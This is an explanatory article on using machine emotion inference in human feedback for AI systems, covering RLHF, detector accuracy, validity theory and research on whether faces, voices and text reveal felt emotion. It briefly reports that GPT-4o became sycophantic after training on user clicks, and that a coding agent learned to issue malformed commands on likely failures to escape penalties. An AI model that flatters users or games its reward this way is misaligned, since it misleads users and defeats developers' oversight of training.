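# Machine Emotion Inference in AI Feedback and Oversight: How Valid It Is and When to Use It

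## How emotion inference enters the feedback given to AI systems

In emotion inference, or affect detection, software guesses a person's emotional state from their face, voice, writing, behaviour, or bodily signals such as heart rate. It grew out of affective computing, a field the computer scientist Rosalind Picard named in the 1990s, and is now used in health care, education, security and human resources. One newer use is interpreting the feedback people give to AI systems. Developers train chatbots and coding assistants partly on human reactions, and a guess about the mood behind a reaction can change how developers use it.

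A programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, and the fix fails. The programmer clicks the thumbs-down button and types "this is useless" as the next message, which an emotion detector labels angry. The company might treat the inferred anger as further evidence that the answer was bad, or as a reason to distrust the click. These policies would have opposite effects on how much the thumbs-down counts. How either would change the assistant depends on how clicks are used in training.

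### From a click to a trained model

The standard method for giving feedback to AI systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a single score per answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

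The judgements can be ratings, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for one answer, or comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better. Developers mostly train on comparisons. The usual link between a comparison and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

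Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

Training then compares the prediction with what the person chose. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. If the person picked A, the loss is about 0.31. If the person picked B, it is about 1.31, and the training step makes a larger change to the two scores, moving them towards each other. A surprising judgement therefore changes the reward model more than an expected one. This is valuable when the rater has spotted a real fault but unwelcome when the judgement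 came from a rater in a temper.

The programmer's thumbs-down rates one answer without comparing it to another. Developers can pair the rejected answer with a better-rated answer to the same prompt, or use a training algorithm designed for single ratings. They can also use the clicks as a separate reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that did this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, on the reasoning that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong."

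### Who gives feedback, and in what form

Much of the comparison data comes from paid raters, whom developers usually hire through specialist data companies. The raters follow long instructions, and their work can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Their choices are not ground truth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgements made under time pressure, within a cultural context and with possible ambiguity, and notes that a rater may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

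Users are the second source, and a far larger one. The third is a small group of human reviewers who examine a model's behaviour before or after release. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, some of its expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because a small group of users had liked it in a trial. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with people too readily. In this case, the testers' vague feeling was better evidence than the trial users' approval.

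Feedback also differs in whether the person meant to give it. A ranking or a thumbs-down is explicit feedback. A frown, a sigh or an annoyed reply is implicit feedback, because someone else decides to read the reaction as a rating. The programmer's click is explicit, while the words "this is useless" are closer to implicit, since the programmer was talking to the assistant and not submitting a rating.

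Implicit feedback appeals to developers mainly because explicit feedback is scarce. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, point out that asking users for their opinion can disrupt what they are doing. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read a chatbot's answers. A reward model given this data predicted the workers' preferences with 64 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for a model given only the text. The data helped, but more than a third of the predictions were still wrong. Liu and colleagues searched chat logs for what users had complained about, and found that this information improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

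*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the closest large-scale equivalent to the programmer's case. The team, which builds Alibaba's Qwen models, had a language model read senior engineers' conversations with a coding assistant and label each reply by what it implied about the assistant's previous answer. Across 535,737 labelled rounds, excluding opening requests, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. Satisfied engineers mostly just moved on to the next request. Because most of the non-neutral replies were negative, a company's decision about how to use negative reactions affects most of the opinion it has.

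### What a detector does with a message, a face or a voice

*Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design that detectors for different signals share. The software cleans the raw signal, for instance by removing background noise from a recording, and extracts features that tend to vary with emotion. A model trained on labelled examples then maps those features to an emotion. A system that uses several signals can merge their features before this step, or run one model per signal and combine the results.

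A system that analyses faces may output a category such as anger, a set of facial movements known as action units, or a pair of scores for valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how excited the person is). In *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) distinguish recognising the expression a face displays from inferring the state behind it, which is harder and typically requires other signals and some context.

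Voice detectors traditionally inferred emotion from pitch, loudness and rhythm. Many now start from a large speech model already trained on a great deal of audio, and add only a small network that outputs the emotion, as *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) explains. Some chatbots take in audio directly, so in principle they need no separate detector. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight such models. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none reported a mildly frustrated voice unless the words were frustrated too. The mildly frustrated voices were synthesised, so the results may differ for human voices.

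Text detectors range from fixed lists of patterns to language models. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of its coding assistant, Claude Code. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code contained a list of text patterns that catches profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks". Such a list takes almost no computation to run, but it misses any complaint its patterns don't cover. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) gives prompts that have a language model label a patient's reply on an automated phone call as frustrated or not frustrated. Some versions include the machine's previous question, so that the model can take into account that the patient is answering it for the second time.

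That kind of context matters for the programmer, who may have meant the assistant's fix or an old function in the codebase. Measuring bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity requires a wearable device or a sensor, and few people wear one for emotion inference while using a coding assistant.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) observe in *Affective AI Safety* that the usual emotion categories count frustration as anger and don't record what the emotion is directed at. The label "angry" therefore doesn't distinguish a programmer who is angry at an AI's answer from one who is angry at a deadline. They add that most training labels come from third parties rather than the people who had the emotion, so a detector learns to predict the emotion others perceive, which may differ from what the person felt.

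### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a company tests its detector on 1,000 messages and reliably knows which writers were angry. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Labelled angry | Not labelled angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer was angry | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Writer was not angry | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of angry writers the detector labels angry (80 of 100, or 80 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of writers who were not angry but were labeled angry (90 of 900, or 10 percent). Precision is the share of "angry" labels that are right (80 of 170, or 47 percent). The detector is correct on 890 of 1,000 messages, even though more than half of its "angry" labels are wrong.

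Precision depends on how common anger is. If only 10 of the 1,000 writers are angry, the same detector catches 8 of them and wrongly labels 99 others, so precision falls to about 7 percent. A buyer therefore can't judge how far to trust a single label from the vendor's recall and false-positive rate alone.

### Four places for the label to act

The company could use the anger label **as the reward**, converting it into a low score for the answer and training the assistant to avoid such scores. The argument for this is that people react anyway, so the signal is abundant and places no extra burden on them. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of robots and software agents that learn from facial reactions, stressed this point. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes the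 same case for language models, citing scale and cost.

Speed is another attraction. The software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into reward signals and can ship a retrained version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent in a live trial. They also argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, because people who need working code notice when they do not get it.

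Cui and colleagues conceded that reactions are hard to read, since a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Even when the reading is right, rewarding an assistant for calm users reinforces both fixing their bugs and soothing them, either of which can make people less angry. Similarly, OpenAI judged that the thumbs data had probably amplified GPT-4o's sycophancy, because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

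**As a filter or weight.** The click is still the feedback, but the emotion label determines how much it counts. The developer multiplies each judgement's loss in the formula above by a weight. A weight of 1 leaves the judgement unchanged, 0 drops it, and 0.5 halves its effect on the reward model. Proponents want to protect the reward model from careless and hostile ratings. For example, a furious user may rate a correct answer badly, and the reward model will learn from that rating.

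Anger does not make a complaint unfair, and the programmer in the example is both angry and right. The Qwen Team separated the two by recording, for each negative reply, whether the complaint was reasonable given what the assistant had done. An emotion label does not include that information. With the counts in the table, a filter that drops every rating labeled "angry" would discard the ratings of 170 people. Of these, 90 were not angry, and an unknown number of the other 80 had good cause to be.

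Discarding data can also train bad behavior. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer issued a malformed command. Composer then learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a bad score. Discarding examples that show anger might have a similar effect, because the model would not be penalized for answers bad enough to enrage people.

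The Qwen Team also tried weights in a setting where the model learns by imitating past conversations. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.8 for assistant text that had drawn a negative reaction raised the average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8 to 44.4 percent. A weight of 0.5 lowered the score to 35.1 percent, and removing the text altogether lowered it to 37.2 percent. The weights applied to the assistant's text, not to users' ratings, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about angry ratings. It does suggest that a small reduction in weight and complete removal can have opposite effects.

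**As a flag for a human.** The label could instead send the conversation to a person, who reads it and decides what to do. This use has the most humane argument behind it, because software can screen every conversation and staff cannot, so a flag may be the only way for someone in distress to reach a human. The need has grown. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. An employer could also use a detector to spot exhaustion or upset in its own raters and reviewers, though EU law largely forbids inferring workers' emotions from biometric data.

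A reviewer can overrule a false alarm, so false alarms do less harm here than in a filter that runs unattended. The table implies 90 wasted reviews for every 80 useful ones, which many companies would accept. When the detector is used to find despair rather than irritation at a bug, the 20 people it missed are a greater concern than the wasted reviews. Recall matters most in that case, but reviewers can't tell when it is low because they never see the missed cases.

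Finally, the company could count the labels and use only the totals. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leaked Claude Code, called its frustration log "just a product health metric", used to see whether users grow more or less frustrated from one release to the next. Kim says the signal does not change how the model responds.

A poor detector is less of a problem for counting than for the other uses. In the table, the true share of angry writers is 10 percent and the detector reports 17. If the true share doubled to 20 percent, it would report 24. Both figures are too high, but they still show the increase. This holds only while the detector's error rates stay the same, and they can change if different people start using the product or if users start writing differently.

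Such a statistic also depends heavily on its definition. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) reports friction in 49.7 percent of about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude, but its screener flags any difficulty or misunderstanding, so the figure does not show that half of all users were annoyed.

Counting emotion labels seems like the safest of these uses as long as the labels are only counted, because no single person's label then has consequences. But Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used for others that users neither expect nor agree to. Without any change to the detector, the entry that logs the programmer's message as negative could later be used to decide whether the thumbs-down counts.

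## Choosing what to infer and what counts as correct

To let the "angry" label decide whether the programmer's thumbs-down counts, the company has to accept four claims:

- "This is useless" sounds angry to people who read it.
- The programmer felt angry while typing it.
- The failed fix caused the anger, rather than a deadline or a slow computer.
- The anger made the programmer a worse judge of the fix.

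The claims form a chain of inferences from a signal to an expression label, from the label to a felt emotion, and from the emotion to both its cause and the quality of the person's judgement. Any of these inferences can fail while the others hold. For instance, some people type harsh words while in a good mood. Most detectors learn from observers' labels, which are evidence only for the first inference.

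### What validity means

Psychologists faced this problem long before emotion detectors existed, because they also measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. They call such a thing a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures it. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to how people interpret and use a test's scores, not to the test itself. On this view, nobody can judge whether an anger detector is valid without knowing what someone wants to conclude from its labels.

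According to Messick, a measure can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct or by picking up things unrelated to it. Claude Code's list of swear words does both, since it misses polite anger and flags programmers who swear habitually. Similarly, *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) points out that people frown when they concentrate, so a robot's software may mistake a focused user for an angry one.

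Messick also counted the social consequences of using a score as part of its validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts his view with the causal account of the psychologist Denny Borsboom, on which a measure is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. On Borsboom's account, a company defending the validity of an "anger" filter would have to show that anger produces the labels, and evidence that the filter improves its product wouldn't be enough.

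Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, made establishing validity more of a procedure, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains its two parts. The interpretation or use argument states every inference from a score to a conclusion or decision, and the validity argument gives the evidence for those inferences. Kane writes that a chain of reasoning is "only as strong as its weakest link," so good evidence for one inference can't make up for a bad inference elsewhere.

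Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that good evidence for each step of an argument may still not support the conclusion, because what one study establishes may differ from what the next step requires. Suppose a vendor shows that its detector agrees with observers about which voices sound angry, and a psychologist shows that people who report feeling angry give harsher ratings. Both findings could be sound without showing that the detector finds harsh raters, because the vendor studied perceived anger and the psychologist studied felt anger. Reynolds gives a real example from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries.

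### What each use has to show

The four uses of an emotion label rely on different parts of the chain, so they also need different standards of correctness.

| Use | What has to be true | What to compare the label with |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The answer caused the reaction, and better answers get better reactions | Independent judgements of the answers |
| Filter or weight | People in this state rate less accurately | The accuracy of their ratings |
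| Flag for a human | The person is in distress, whatever the cause | The person's own account |
| Count | The detector's error rates stay the same over time | Fresh labelled samples from each period |

A distress flag depends most on the step from label to feeling, since its purpose is to find people who are suffering. It depends less on identifying the cause, which a reviewer can look into. Identifying the cause is essential for a reward. A filter depends on the last step, from emotion to judgement. Even if the detector correctly finds every angry programmer, the filter does harm if angry programmers judge fixes as accurately as calm ones do.

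A company can sometimes skip part of the chain. If experts have checked a sample of ratings, the company can measure directly whether ratings labelled "angry" are wrong more often than the rest, without claiming anything about what the raters felt. In Reynolds's terms, such a study bypasses the earlier evidence instead of extending it. But the result holds only for those raters and that product. The company also can no longer say that it drops ratings because people were angry, since the label might reflect bluntness or a dialect instead.

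People can also like how a system uses an emotion label when the label is a poor guide to their feelings. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, a robot botched a delivery and then apologised, either with a fixed sentence or with one adapted to the emotion that a vision-language model had inferred from video. Of 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology. The model's descriptions matched participants' own accounts about equally well whether or not they preferred it, so accuracy doesn't seem to explain the preference. Accuracy may not matter for a polite apology, but it would matter a great deal if the same inference were used to decide whose ratings to keep.

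### Three measures of agreement

Studies of the step from label to feeling report how well two sets of labels agree, and three statistics come up repeatedly.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. The invented detector from the earlier table, with 47 percent precision and 80 percent recall, has an F1 of 0.59. When a study covers many emotions, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the average.

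Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two sources agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at its usual rate. The invented detector labelled 890 of 1,000 messages correctly, so $p_o$ is 0.89. It labelled 17 percent of messages angry, and 10 percent of writers were angry. The two sources would agree by chance on "angry" in 0.17 × 0.10 of cases and on "not angry" in 0.83 × 0.90, so $p_e$ is 0.764. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or 0.53. This is much lower than 0.89 because few writers were angry, so most of the agreement would be expected by chance.

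For ratings on a scale, such as valence and arousal, researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator contains the covariance $s_{xy}$, which is large when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The denominator contains their variances and the squared gap between their averages. A CCC of 1 means identical ratings, and 0 means no agreement. If three speakers rate their own arousal 2, 3 and 4, and an observer rates them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is only 0.57 because each of the observer's ratings is one point too high.

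### Observers and the people they observe

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested whether models trained on observers' ratings can predict what speakers report feeling. They trained models on MSP-Podcast, 237 hours of podcast speech with valence and arousal ratings from outside listeners, then tested them on two other collections. In MuSE, people talked for about two minutes at a time, without acting, and rated their own state straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations, then later watched themselves on video and rated short segments. The table gives the CCC for the observers and for the audio model.

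| | MuSE arousal | MuSE valence | IEMOCAP arousal | IEMOCAP valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers and speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Audio model and observers | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Audio model and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the natural monologues of MuSE, the audio model predicted fairly well how excited a speaker would sound to others, but not how excited the speaker felt. Text models did better on valence, with agreement of about 0.63 with observers but only about 0.31 with the speakers. Human observers agreed with the speakers no better than the models did, so the models aren't the main cause of the gap. A model that perfectly predicted the observers' arousal labels would be predicting something almost unrelated to the speakers' own reports.

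This is a problem for detecting anger in particular. Anger and dejection are both unpleasant and differ largely in arousal, so a detector that recovers some valence and no arousal might detect that the programmer is unhappy but not whether they are angry or dejected.

Agreement was much higher in IEMOCAP than in MuSE, and El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the self-reports is the likely reason. People who rate a feeling right after having it can draw on the feeling itself, while those who rate it later from a video partly judge it as an observer would, from what they see and hear. This is plausible, but the two collections differ in other ways. IEMOCAP used actors, who set out to make emotions visible, and each of its ratings covers about four seconds of speech, compared with two minutes in MuSE. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Until someone does, a company that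 collects self-reports to test a detector should at least avoid mixing reports made right away with reports made from a recording.

The team also found that the models did well when the content mattered most to the speaker. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, scored how much each sample mattered to the speaker from 1 to 5, considering for instance whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. Agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the samples rated as mattering most. For those rated as mattering least, it was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. If this holds up, it is encouraging for distress flags, because people in distress are usually talking about things that matter to them, but less encouraging for routine work chat.

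The results warrant caution, partly because the highest figures came from gpt-oss-20B, which had also scored the stories' significance. People checked only a tenth of those scores, looking for obvious errors. Significant stories may also be more extreme, either very happy or very sad, and a wide spread of ratings makes a high CCC easier to reach. The team reports almost no correlation between significance and valence, but a linear correlation would miss a pattern in which very happy and very sad stories both score high on significance.

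### The same gap in writing

The study closest to the programmer's situation, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), had 179 people play customers in written customer-service chats with what they believed was a chatbot. Human operators wrote the replies and deliberately steered some chats towards a bad ending. Each participant later labelled the emotions in one conversation, and three outsiders labelled the conversations too. The outsiders' agreement with one another was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows several labels per message, while their agreement with the participants averaged 0.21.

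Participants and outsiders agreed on anger more often than on most emotions, but still not often. Of the messages that either group labelled angry, both groups labelled 23 percent angry. Milder irritation was harder to spot. The messages that participants marked as annoyed overlapped almost as much with those the outsiders called neutral (12 percent) as with those they called annoyed (15 percent). Since the participants were playing a role, real customers might show their feelings more. The participants labelled their messages afterwards and still disagreed with the outsiders, which also weakens the idea that looking back is enough to bring self-reports into line with observers. Perhaps reviewing a video brings a person closer to the observer's view than rereading a chat log does.

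*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and language models identify the emotions that social media users report in their own posts. 123 users labelled 729 of their posts using 27 emotion categories and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, three of whom shared the user's age group, gender and race, and three of whom differed on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 did the same task. Measured against the users' own labels, average F1 was 0.40 for the language models, 0.32 for the annotators similar to the user and 0.28 for the others. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

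The models' lead came from recall. They found half of the emotions that authors had marked, while the similar annotators found 29 percent, but both groups had a precision of 0.38. With 28 options, some errors are also small, such as choosing joy where the author chose excitement. But the task was easier than inferring a feeling, because the researchers asked authors which emotions the post expressed, not which ones they had felt. Even so, readers often failed to identify the emotions that the author believed the post expressed. One author wrote only "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and marked love, excitement and optimism. Others marked "neutral" on posts full of emotional language.

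Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured felt and expressed emotions separately. They asked 1,101 people for posts about events that had moved them, and asked which emotions they had felt at the event and which they had expressed in the post. In about a tenth of the posts, the main emotion felt differed from the main one expressed, and readers' F1 was 0.25 lower on those posts. Writers tended to leave out negative emotions and rarely added new ones. A company that relies on text will therefore probably miss some anger entirely.

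None of these studies tested the strongest language models of 2026, which may be better at picking up hints. But even a perfect reader would have trouble inferring an emotion the writer chose to leave out.

### From the feeling to its cause

Bagdon and colleagues also studied the causes of emotions by asking both authors and readers to describe the event behind each post. Readers' F1 for the emotion was 0.34 where the two descriptions were least alike and 0.61 where they were most alike. Some of this difference may arise because clearly written posts reveal both the event and the emotion. But training a model on the authors' descriptions of the events instead of the posts raised its F1 from 0.51 to 0.60, which suggests that knowing what happened helps identify the emotion.

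Knowing the cause of an emotion is part of what makes the emotion recognisable, so a detector doesn't identify the emotion first and then look for its cause. This partly helps with a coding assistant, because the detector can use the request, the failed fix and the reply in the conversation log. But the log doesn't contain the programmer's deadline or the argument at lunch. If those caused the anger, the detector will tend to attribute it to the failed fix, the only bad event on record.

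### When people misjudge their own emotions

All of this treats the person's own report as the correct answer, and that report can be wrong. People forget, revise their account of how they felt, or give the answer that seems respectable. Hong and colleagues found that their model's descriptions were closer to observers' accounts (a text similarity of 0.86) than to participants' own (0.69). The two figures come from different tasks, and the gap may also reflect that participants reported their feelings after the handover and could have rationalised them. Li and colleagues kept some labels that looked spurious, reasoning that nobody can check a report of a feeling from outside. A defender of emotion inference could argue that the fault lies in the self-reports rather than the detectors.

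Poor self-reports can't explain all of the disagreement. If they were mostly noise, nothing would predict them, but in El-Tawil and colleagues' data, valence ratings were quite predictable when the subject mattered to the speaker. The objection is stronger for arousal, where agreement was near zero. That could mean that excitement doesn't show or that people are poor at rating how excited they are, and we can't tell which from this study.

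Replacing the person's own report with labels from observers who agree doesn't help either. In Labat and colleagues' customer chats, outside observers agreed almost perfectly on which messages were grateful, with a kappa of 0.96. Yet of the messages that either the observers or the participants marked as grateful, only 28 percent were marked by both. The most likely explanation is that the observers relied on the words "thank you", which people also type just to end a chat. Observers can agree because they share a labeling convention, and a detector trained on their labels will learn that convention.

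Inoshita (2026) offers a more philosophical reply in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*. Inoshita accepts that people can be wrong about their own emotions but still gives them the final say, because they know the context, personal history and goals that give a feeling its meaning. Much of the paper is a statistical argument about observers. If two of five annotators choose "confused", two choose "disappointed" and one chooses "neutral", a detector may still output "confused" with high confidence, and nobody can tell from that confidence whether a larger panel would also be split. This is a good reason to distrust a single label, but it doesn't by itself show that the person is right, because it concerns how observers vary and not what anyone felt. The case for the person's authority rests on the claim about context, which seems sound for a programmer who knows about the deadline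 and weaker for someone who is hiding distress or has not recognised it.

The quality of self-reports also depends on how people think their answers will be used. A rater who learns that the company discards ratings made in anger has a reason to report being calm. A company that wants honest reports to test a detector against has to collect them when nothing depends on the answer.

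## Whether people show what they feel

No detector can find the programmer's anger in their face, voice or typing if it never shows there. Psychologists use the term expression-emotion coherence for how closely felt emotion and outward signals are linked. They have run experiments on it since the 1920s, mostly on faces, and still disagree about how to interpret the results.

### What the theories predict

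Basic emotion theory, whose best-known proponent is the psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression. In anger, the brows furrow, the eyes widen and the lips tighten. Later proponents such as Dacher Keltner and Jessica Tracy have proposed expressions for other emotions, including pride and embarrassment. Proponents treat each expression as a prototype around which real expressions vary, and they attribute larger differences to something other than the emotion, such as a social rule against scowling at customers.

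Constructionists, among them Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell, doubt that each emotion has a prototypical expression. In Barrett's view, "anger" names a varied set of episodes in which a person might scowl, smile, laugh or stare, depending on the situation. She treats this variation as part of the emotion rather than as noise. Context also changes how observers interpret an expression. Barrett's example in *Context Reconsidered* is a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams, whose expression means something different to readers once they learn that she had just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open.

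In Alan Fridlund's behavioural ecology view, facial displays are signals that people use to influence each other. A scowl warns someone to back off, so whether a person scowls depends on who else is there and what the person wants from them. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes two field studies of winning judo fighters that fit this view. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other produced a Duchenne smile, which also wrinkles the corners of the eyes and which many psychologists regard as the sign of real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' self-reported happiness did.

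The theories differ on whether a programmer sitting alone with a failed fix will scowl. Ekman's suggests at least a partial scowl, since there is nobody to hide it from. Under Fridlund's, the programmer has less reason to scowl, unless they treat the assistant as someone to signal to. Barrett's supports no firm prediction without more information about the person and the situation.

In *The Great Expressions Debate*, Scarantino (2015) interviewed Keltner (with his colleague Daniel Cordaro), Fridlund and Russell as representatives of the rival traditions. The sides may be closer than they appear. The review *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* argues that Barrett and Ekman are each right to reject the view they attribute to the other, and that they disagree much less than they think. Keltner and Cordaro themselves wrote in 2017 that no set of facial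 movements or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion.

The theories matter for emotion detection because of what they imply about the observer. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) explain in *The emotion–facial expression link* that, in the basic emotion view, recognition doesn't depend on who is looking, because the face itself displays the emotion. Software could then recognize emotions as well as a person. They add that the developers of several automatic recognition tools took the link between feeling and face for granted.

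### How a coherence experiment works

*Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) describes the usual way to test whether people show what they feel. Researchers induce an emotion, check that participants felt it (normally by self-report), measure their facial expressions, and calculate how closely the expressions match the feeling.

*Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) analysed recordings of Japanese students who had watched emotional film clips alone. A camera built into the computer filmed them secretly, because people who know they are on camera may adjust their faces. After each clip, the students rated 16 emotions from 0 to 8. Two evaluators who didn't know the hypothesis picked the moment of strongest visible reaction in each recording. The team coded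 these moments with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which describes a face as a set of muscle movements without naming any emotion.

Researchers showed students a scene from *When Harry Met Sally* to amuse them, but the first ten felt more embarrassed and confused than amused, so the researchers replaced the clip. If nobody had asked the students how they felt, their faces would have counted as evidence that amused people don't smile.

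Researchers can summarise the results of such an experiment in several ways:

- **The share of people who react** is the proportion who show the predicted face, or part of it, during the emotion.
- **The between-person correlation** measures whether people who report more of the emotion show more of the expression.
- **The within-person correlation** measures whether one person's expression is stronger at the moments when that person reports feeling more.

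The within-person and between-person correlations can differ a great deal. Suppose one programmer scowls at everything and another barely changes expression when furious. Comparing their faces would mislead us about who is angrier, even if each scowls more as they get angrier. Reisenzein and colleagues consider the within-person correlation the most informative of the three and the between-person correlation the least.

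### Why amusement shows and anger mostly doesn't

The table gives the main figures that Reisenzein and colleagues collected from laboratory experiments, nearly all with adults.

| Emotion | People who showed the predicted face | Average within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% smiled at single jokes, 90% at an unexpected funny event | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Other positive emotions | No figures | 0.04 to 0.36 |
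| Surprise | Whole face 0 to 8%; part of it usually a minority | 0.46 |
| Disgust | Part of the face 11 to 37% in most studies | 0.04 to 0.35 |
| Sadness | No figures | 0.10 to 0.40, but 0.74 in one study |
| Anger | 4% in one study of children | 0.19 |
| Fear | Whole face 0%; part of it 6 to 33% | 0.06 to 0.11 |

The evidence on anger, the emotion that matters most for the programmer's thumbs-down, is thin. The 4 percent comes from an experiment in which seven- and eight-year-olds lost a game and a prize to an opponent who cheated. The 0.19 comes from people who imagined annoying scenes while electrodes measured the muscle that furrows the brow. Between-person correlations for anger ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, and the highest came from a stress test in which the experimenter harassed the participants. None of these figures is a good estimate for adults annoyed at software, though they give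 little reason to expect a high one. The 0.74 for sadness also needs caution, because the film showed a woman crying and viewers may have just copied her expression.

Reisenzein and colleagues doubt that the low coherence between emotion and facial expression generally arises because emotions are too weak to show or because people hide them, as defenders of Ekman's theory can argue. Even moderate amusement shows on the face, and in direct tests, facial expressions did not match surprise or sadness more closely when those emotions were stronger. Using electrodes to detect movements too small to see doesn't raise the correlations either. Hiding is a doubtful explanation because coherence for most emotions stayed low when participants were alone. Poor methods are also an unlikely explanation, since the same methods found high coherence for amusement.

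It is not clear why amusement is different. Humour may be inherently social, so that even people reading cartoons alone behave a little as if they had company. A friend's presence makes people smile and laugh more even when it doesn't make them more amused. If humour is social in this way, that would support Fridlund's view, and it would mean that the expression that best matches its emotion in the literature does so partly because people use it to communicate.

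Smiles are a poor measure of satisfaction with an AI system. Smiling correlates much more strongly with amusement than with other positive emotions, and a programmer whose bug has been fixed is pleased or relieved, but rarely amused.

A furrowed brow is the most common visible sign of anger, but it is also the most common one seen in sadness and fear, and in at least one set of experiments it was the most common reaction to disgusting things. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that it may reflect something these states share, such as an unpleasant feeling, a blocked goal or mental effort. Fixing code involves many blocked goals and much mental effort, so a furrowed brow during that work may not indicate anger.

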